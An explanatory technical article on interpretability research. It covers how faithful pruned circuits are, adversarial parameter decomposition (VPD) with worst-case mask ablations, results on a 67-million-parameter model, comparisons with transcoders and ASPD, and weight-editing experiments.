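It is also unclear how to score a circuit's faithfulness. Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating each one hurt the original model, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep other activations in their normal range, so Drori didn't trust this measure either.

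In the comments on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reported similar problems and proposed ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the omitted nodes. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that pruning their own graphs without an adversary left them far smaller, but that these smaller graphs failed under adversarial ablation.

Better pruning could change OpenAI's main result as well as individual circuits. If unfaithful shortcuts make circuits smaller, and sparse models allow more such shortcuts than dense models do, the pruning could account for part of the 16-fold difference. Drori suggests choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then repeating the comparison.

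Some evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on finding small circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in one of OpenAI's models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and the dense language model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were individually interpretable, far more than in the dense ones. This suggests that sparse training makes a network's parts easier to understand, even if pruning can misrepresent how they work together.

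## Testing against the worst-case ablation, 2026

Putting back some of the parts that pruning removed can expose a false circuit. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues built this test into the training of a decomposition. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because the team had already used APD), extends stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). It removes unimportant subcomponents at random, but it also searches for the removals that do the most damage and trains the subcomponents to withstand them.

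### A condition on every mask

As in SPD, a subcomponent with causal importance g_c can have any mask from g_c to 1, and a number r_c between 0 and 1 sets where in that range the mask falls. VPD's condition is that the output should stay approximately the same for every choice of these numbers:

f(x | W′(r)) ≈ f(x | W) for all r

Here W is the model's weights and W′(r) is the masked weights. Each matrix also has a leftover component that makes the sum exact. Its importance is always 0, so removing it must also preserve the output.

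Nobody can check every choice of r, and random draws miss rare failures. With thousands of unimportant subcomponents, every random draw leaves about half of their material in place, so the draws all test much the same thing. If the output breaks only when 20 particular masks are all below 0.1, a random draw has a one in 10²⁰ chance of revealing the failure.

VPD finds bad masks by gradient ascent. It calculates how the KL divergence from the original model would change if each r_c moved slightly, moves each one in the direction that increases the divergence, and clips the results to between 0 and 1. The 2×2 lookup table from the discussion of weight sums shows the effect. On x1, its squared error is (m_B − m_R)²/2, which averages 1/12 under random masks. If the ascent starts at m_B = 0.6 and m_R = 0.5, the gradient pushes m_B up to 1 and m_R down to 0, where the error is 1/2. The worst error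 is six times the average on both x1 and x2, so the importance penalty β would have to exceed 3/2, instead of 1/4, for the lookup table to have a lower loss than the natural split.

A full search at every training step would be too slow, so VPD takes only three steps of ascent, starting from the masks it found previously. Bushnaq and colleagues report that without this search, training produced decompositions that looked fine under random masks, but adversarially chosen masks could make their predictions worse than random guesses.

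### Five losses

VPD's training loss has five terms:

- the KL divergence from the original model under the worst masks found
- the same divergence under random masks, which keeps training from stalling early on
- SPD's penalty on importance, added up over all positions
- a penalty on subcomponents that are important at many positions
- the squared size of the leftover components

The fourth term is new. A rank-one subcomponent can combine two unrelated mechanisms that are never used at the same time, and the importance penalty is no lower if they are separated. Suppose such a subcomponent is important at eight positions, four for each mechanism. Its importance penalty is 8, and two separate subcomponents would have a total penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. For a subcomponent that is important at n positions, the new term is n log₂(1 + n). That gives 8 log₂9, or about 25, for the combined subcomponent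 and 2 × 4 log₂5, or about 19, for the separate ones.

The researchers also prevented masks from falling slightly below zero, which SPD had allowed. This removed most of the false splitting that SPD showed when its importance penalty was too strong.

The network that assigns the importances is an eight-layer transformer reading the model's activations at every layer and position. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model that VPD decomposed. A network of that size could in principle predict the next token itself and encode the prediction in its choice of subcomponents. The masks limit this because a high importance forces a subcomponent to stay, while a low one only allows it to be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues note that training with the importances themselves as masks would easily reach almost perfect reconstruction without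 capturing any more of the model's computation.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

The condition on masks also makes it possible to combine explanations. Suppose that a set of subcomponents S1 explains the output on input x1, and S2 explains it on x2. The union of the two sets contains everything that x1 needs, plus some subcomponents that are unimportant on x1. Keeping the union and removing the rest is therefore a permitted ablation for x1, and by the same reasoning for x2:

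f(x1 | S1) ≈ f(x1 | S1 ∪ S2)

f(x2 | S2) ≈ f(x2 | S1 ∪ S2)

Researchers could start by explaining single prompts, merge those explanations into an account of one behavior, such as how the model closes brackets, and continue towards an account of the whole model. The entries in a lookup table can't be merged this way. In the 2×2 example, A alone handles x1 and B alone handles x2, but together they turn x1 into (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0).

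Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a related check with their targeted variant of VPD, which decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs. They decomposed a four-layer model separately for the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and also for both together. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 closely matched a subcomponent from a single-prompt decomposition. The two prompts are nearly identical, so this is an easy case. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own decomposition is robust enough for large-scale merging.

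### A small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents and left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. By the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were still live, meaning their average importance was more than negligible. On average, about 205 had some importance at any one position, which is eight or nine per matrix.

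The table shows the model's cross-entropy loss with different masks. All but the first row leave out the leftover components. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept whole | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
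| Masks equal to the importances | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise from 2.71 to 3.02 lowers the typical probability of the right token from about one in 15 to one in 20. That is a modest drop for a description that uses 2% of the live subcomponents, but the important subcomponents alone don't reproduce the improvements from the last 88% of training. Random masks also do better than removing every supposedly unimportant subcomponent, so those subcomponents must still contribute something.

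The worst-case results are much weaker. To measure them, the researchers searched for new masks on a batch of 128 texts.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. From 160 steps on, the masked model's divergence is higher than that, so it is confidently wrong, even though the search could reduce only what the decomposition marks as wholly or partly unimportant. The decomposition therefore meets its own condition only when the search is weak.

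Its quality also varies by layer. The second layer has only 848 live subcomponents, compared with 3,709 in the first, and those in its MLP interact unusually often. The researchers suspect something went wrong there.

### The princess and her crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues held the decomposition fixed and trained new importances for this one token, with a penalty for every subcomponent kept. They did this once with random and adversarial masks, and once with neither. The table gives the probability of "her" when only the selected subcomponents remain, and when masks bring back some of the others.

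| Method of pruning | Subcomponents | Others removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| With neither | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Under 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two readable routes. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", through attention in the last layer. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Four steps of gradient ascent, which change only the masks of other subcomponents, almost eliminate the prediction of "her". Pruning with random masks alone gave 14 subcomponents, which failed in the same way. By the usual standards of circuit research, the six subcomponents would be an excellent result, especially since they also predict "her" after "The lady lost", and testing them with random masks would have strengthened that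 impression.

The two routes are real. They also carry the largest contributions in the 150-part graph, and deleting one of their subcomponents from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The six subcomponents mislead only if someone takes them for everything the prediction depends on. Other subcomponents favour other words, and the model needs more than these six to counteract them.

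The 150-part graph isn't complete either. Under attack, its probability for "her" falls below the model's 0.586, and without the other subcomponents it rises to 1.000. The pruning rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's own probability, so it could discard subcomponents that make the model less certain without penalty. OpenAI's pruning method has the same weakness. The attack was also limited, because it chose the worst masks only for subcomponents with some importance on the original prompt and drew the rest at random.

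For "The prince lost his crown", the researchers found a graph of 160 subcomponents. It shares 95 of them with the princess graph, including the route that responds to "lost" but none that carry femaleness. Pruning without an adversary again left only six. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with just those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it uses male pronouns by default.

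In a second case, a weak test led to a wrong prediction about the model. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Deleting a group of attention subcomponents in the second layer lowers this to 0.015. The researchers deleted the same group from their 158-part graph. When they ran the graph with everything outside it removed, the probability stayed near 1.000, as if the group didn't matter. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the real model's 0.015.

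### Why full robustness is too strict

The condition on every mask would also rule out some good explanations. In a network that uses superposition, the circuits that are idle on an input still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each randomly add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity. The total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which the network can tolerate. But an adversary that removes every circuit with a negative contribution leaves about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. The condition would require us to call nearly all the idle circuits important, although the network makes no real use of them.

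When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch, because they want it to find systematic faults, where one set of masks damages many inputs. In the example, a circuit that adds 0.01 on one input is equally likely to add 0.01 or −0.01 on the next. If the signs are independent, the best single choice of circuits for 128 inputs shifts the total by only about 3.5 on average, instead of the 50 possible when the adversary chooses separately for each input.

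Training uses a scheme that takes less compute. Each place in the batch has its own masks, which carry over from one training step to the next while the texts change. The adversary has only three steps to adjust the masks to each new text, so it can't fit them very closely to that text's noise.

Sharing masks makes the test less rigorous. Masks that ruin one text in 128 barely raise the batch average, so the search is unlikely to find them. This matters when looking for a mechanism that operates only on rare inputs. The argument for merging explanations also becomes approximate, because it relied on the condition holding for each input separately. But a union of two explanations is not tuned to the noise of a particular text, so moderate robustness may be enough to protect it.

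How much robustness to demand is an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the requirement on the intended use. If someone wants to delete what a model knows about biology, the decomposition should withstand the deletions they might plausibly try, on the texts they care about. This standard is sensible for editing, but it makes mechanistic faithfulness a matter of degree that depends on the purpose. It also doesn't justify the divergence of 40.2. The search that found this divergence had to use the same masks across 128 texts, so noise in single inputs probably doesn't fully explain it. The researchers think much greater robustness is possible.

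### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. With each method trained on its usual loss, VPD raised the model's loss less than the transcoders did at the same level of sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or the number of weights involved.

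The comparison favours VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations. The researchers therefore trained transcoders on the final output as well. They also varied each transcoder's input, using either the original model's activations or those of the altered model, which include the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much each replacement raised the loss.

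| Method | Original activations | Activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when the objectives are matched. The best transcoders do better than VPD under the conditions they trained in, but much worse under the others. Transcoders that trained with earlier errors had evidently learned to correct them. The model has no such errors, so this correction is invented structure, which a low loss under the training conditions would have hidden. VPD is more stable partly because it trains on many different partial ablations, and partly because its subcomponents keep the model's architecture and nonlinearities, which gives them less room to compensate. These results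 don't show that transcoders trained with the usual layer-by-layer loss learn the same kind of correction.

Transcoders also tend to split features as they grow. When the researchers varied VPD's capacity from half to four times that of the main decomposition, the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972). The number of live transcoder features grew roughly in line with capacity. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't use spare capacity to make finer pieces.

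A second test of splitting is weaker. For each subcomponent in the smallest VPD decomposition, the researchers counted the close matches in the largest, meaning those with a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. Only 2.7% had more than one, compared with 57% of features in a similar test on per-layer transcoders. However, VPD subcomponents don't match well even between runs of the same size. When only the random seed differed, the most similar output direction in the other run had an average similarity of 0.48. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no close match, whether or not they had split.

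For comparison, the average similarity between seeds was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained with their usual loss and 0.44 for those trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and suggest that many may be equally faithful. If so, several explanations can still fit the same network even under VPD's constraints.

### Editing the weights

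If subcomponents are real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that matters mainly on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its output direction with the one that favours the token "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The researchers compared this edit with LoRA, a standard way to adapt a model by training a small, low-rank addition to its weights. They trained each LoRA on short passages around emoticons, with a penalty for changing other predictions. With 10 passages, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 passages, it disturbed both less. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable example. The edit shows that the subcomponent has roughly the role its label describes, but not that decomposition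 is the better way to edit a model.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tried a more demanding edit on a 12-layer model. They swapped the output directions of two subcomponents, one specific to "import numpy as" and the other to "import pandas as". The model then completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The swap worked, but they tried it on only two pairs of subcomponents. This success is better evidence of faithfulness than another deletion would be, because training had included tests of shrinking and removing subcomponents but not of rewiring them.

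They also extracted the subcomponents that the four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. Running only these kept the model's predictions fairly close to the original on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6), but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested.

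### Tests on larger models

By mid-2026, the largest model fully decomposed with VPD had 67 million parameters, and the method's developers had done most of the testing. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) provide an outside test in *Weights Read and Write Features*, although they were also promoting a rival method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

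One of their tests measures readability by having a language model pick the odd one out of five passages, four on which one subcomponent is active and one on which a different subcomponent is. Guessing gives a score of 0.2. Bushnaq and colleagues had used a similar test on their small model, and when they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders.

Another test measures editing. Cao and colleagues deleted the subcomponents that seemed to drive one feature of a sparse autoencoder and measured how much that feature changed compared with the others. They divided this score by the score for deleting random subcomponents, so a value of 1 is no better than chance.

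| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, ASPD | Editing, VPD | Editing, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

VPD scored at or near chance on both tests in the two larger models, and ignoring low importances didn't help. These results may understate what the method can do, because Cao and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens, while the original decomposition used about 13 billion. They also used the same importance penalty for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD is very sensitive to this setting, which usually needs tuning for each model. But an extra run that adjusted the penalty automatically didn't change Cao and colleagues' conclusions. There is not yet good evidence that VPD works on large models.

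ASPD's higher scores don't show that it is more faithful. It ties each piece of a matrix to a feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. It doesn't require the pieces to sum to the weights or the output to survive ablations. Cao and colleagues left out the losses that would enforce these requirements because they had mixed or negative effects on the scores. Without them, ASPD can to some extent compute the output differently from the original matrix, as a transcoder can. Readable pieces and local edits are useful, but readability doesn't establish faithfulness, since a lookup table could also have readable entries.

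### Circuits that are always active

VPD separates mechanisms by when the model uses them, so it may have difficulty separating general abilities that the model uses on most text. If a matrix contains two rank-one mechanisms that are both important at every position, many other pairs of rank-one pieces have the same sum and the same penalties, so training does not favor the true pair.

VPD can find some mechanisms of this kind. In the second layer, one query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Together they make several attention heads attend to the most recent tokens. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, that attention disappeared in all those heads, so the mechanism is spread across them. This shows that VPD can find one constant mechanism, but not that it can separate two that are always active in the same matrix. If instead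 each is idle on some inputs where the other is in use, separating them lowers the penalty, but it is still uncertain whether training finds the split in practice.

### Nodes and edges

Even a perfectly robust set of subcomponents wouldn't show how they work together. To draw a graph for a prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate each connection by multiplying the gradient of the later subcomponent's activation with respect to the earlier one's by the earlier one's activation and importance. Adversarial masks test which nodes belong in the graph, but not the edges. Since the edges come from gradients, they have the saturation problem that integrated gradients was introduced to solve in 2017. For example, an attention head that already attends almost entirely to one token barely responds to small changes, so the graph can understate the effect of removing an earlier subcomponent.

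The graph also can't compute the model's output, because an edge gives the strength of an influence on one prompt but not the function that turns one activation into another. In an MLP, that function runs through thousands of nonlinear neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how often subcomponents act strongly on the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs interact little, and many of the strong interactions involve a small group that interacts with nearly everything. They find this encouraging, but say they can't yet tell whether these interactions are simple enough to reverse-engineer.
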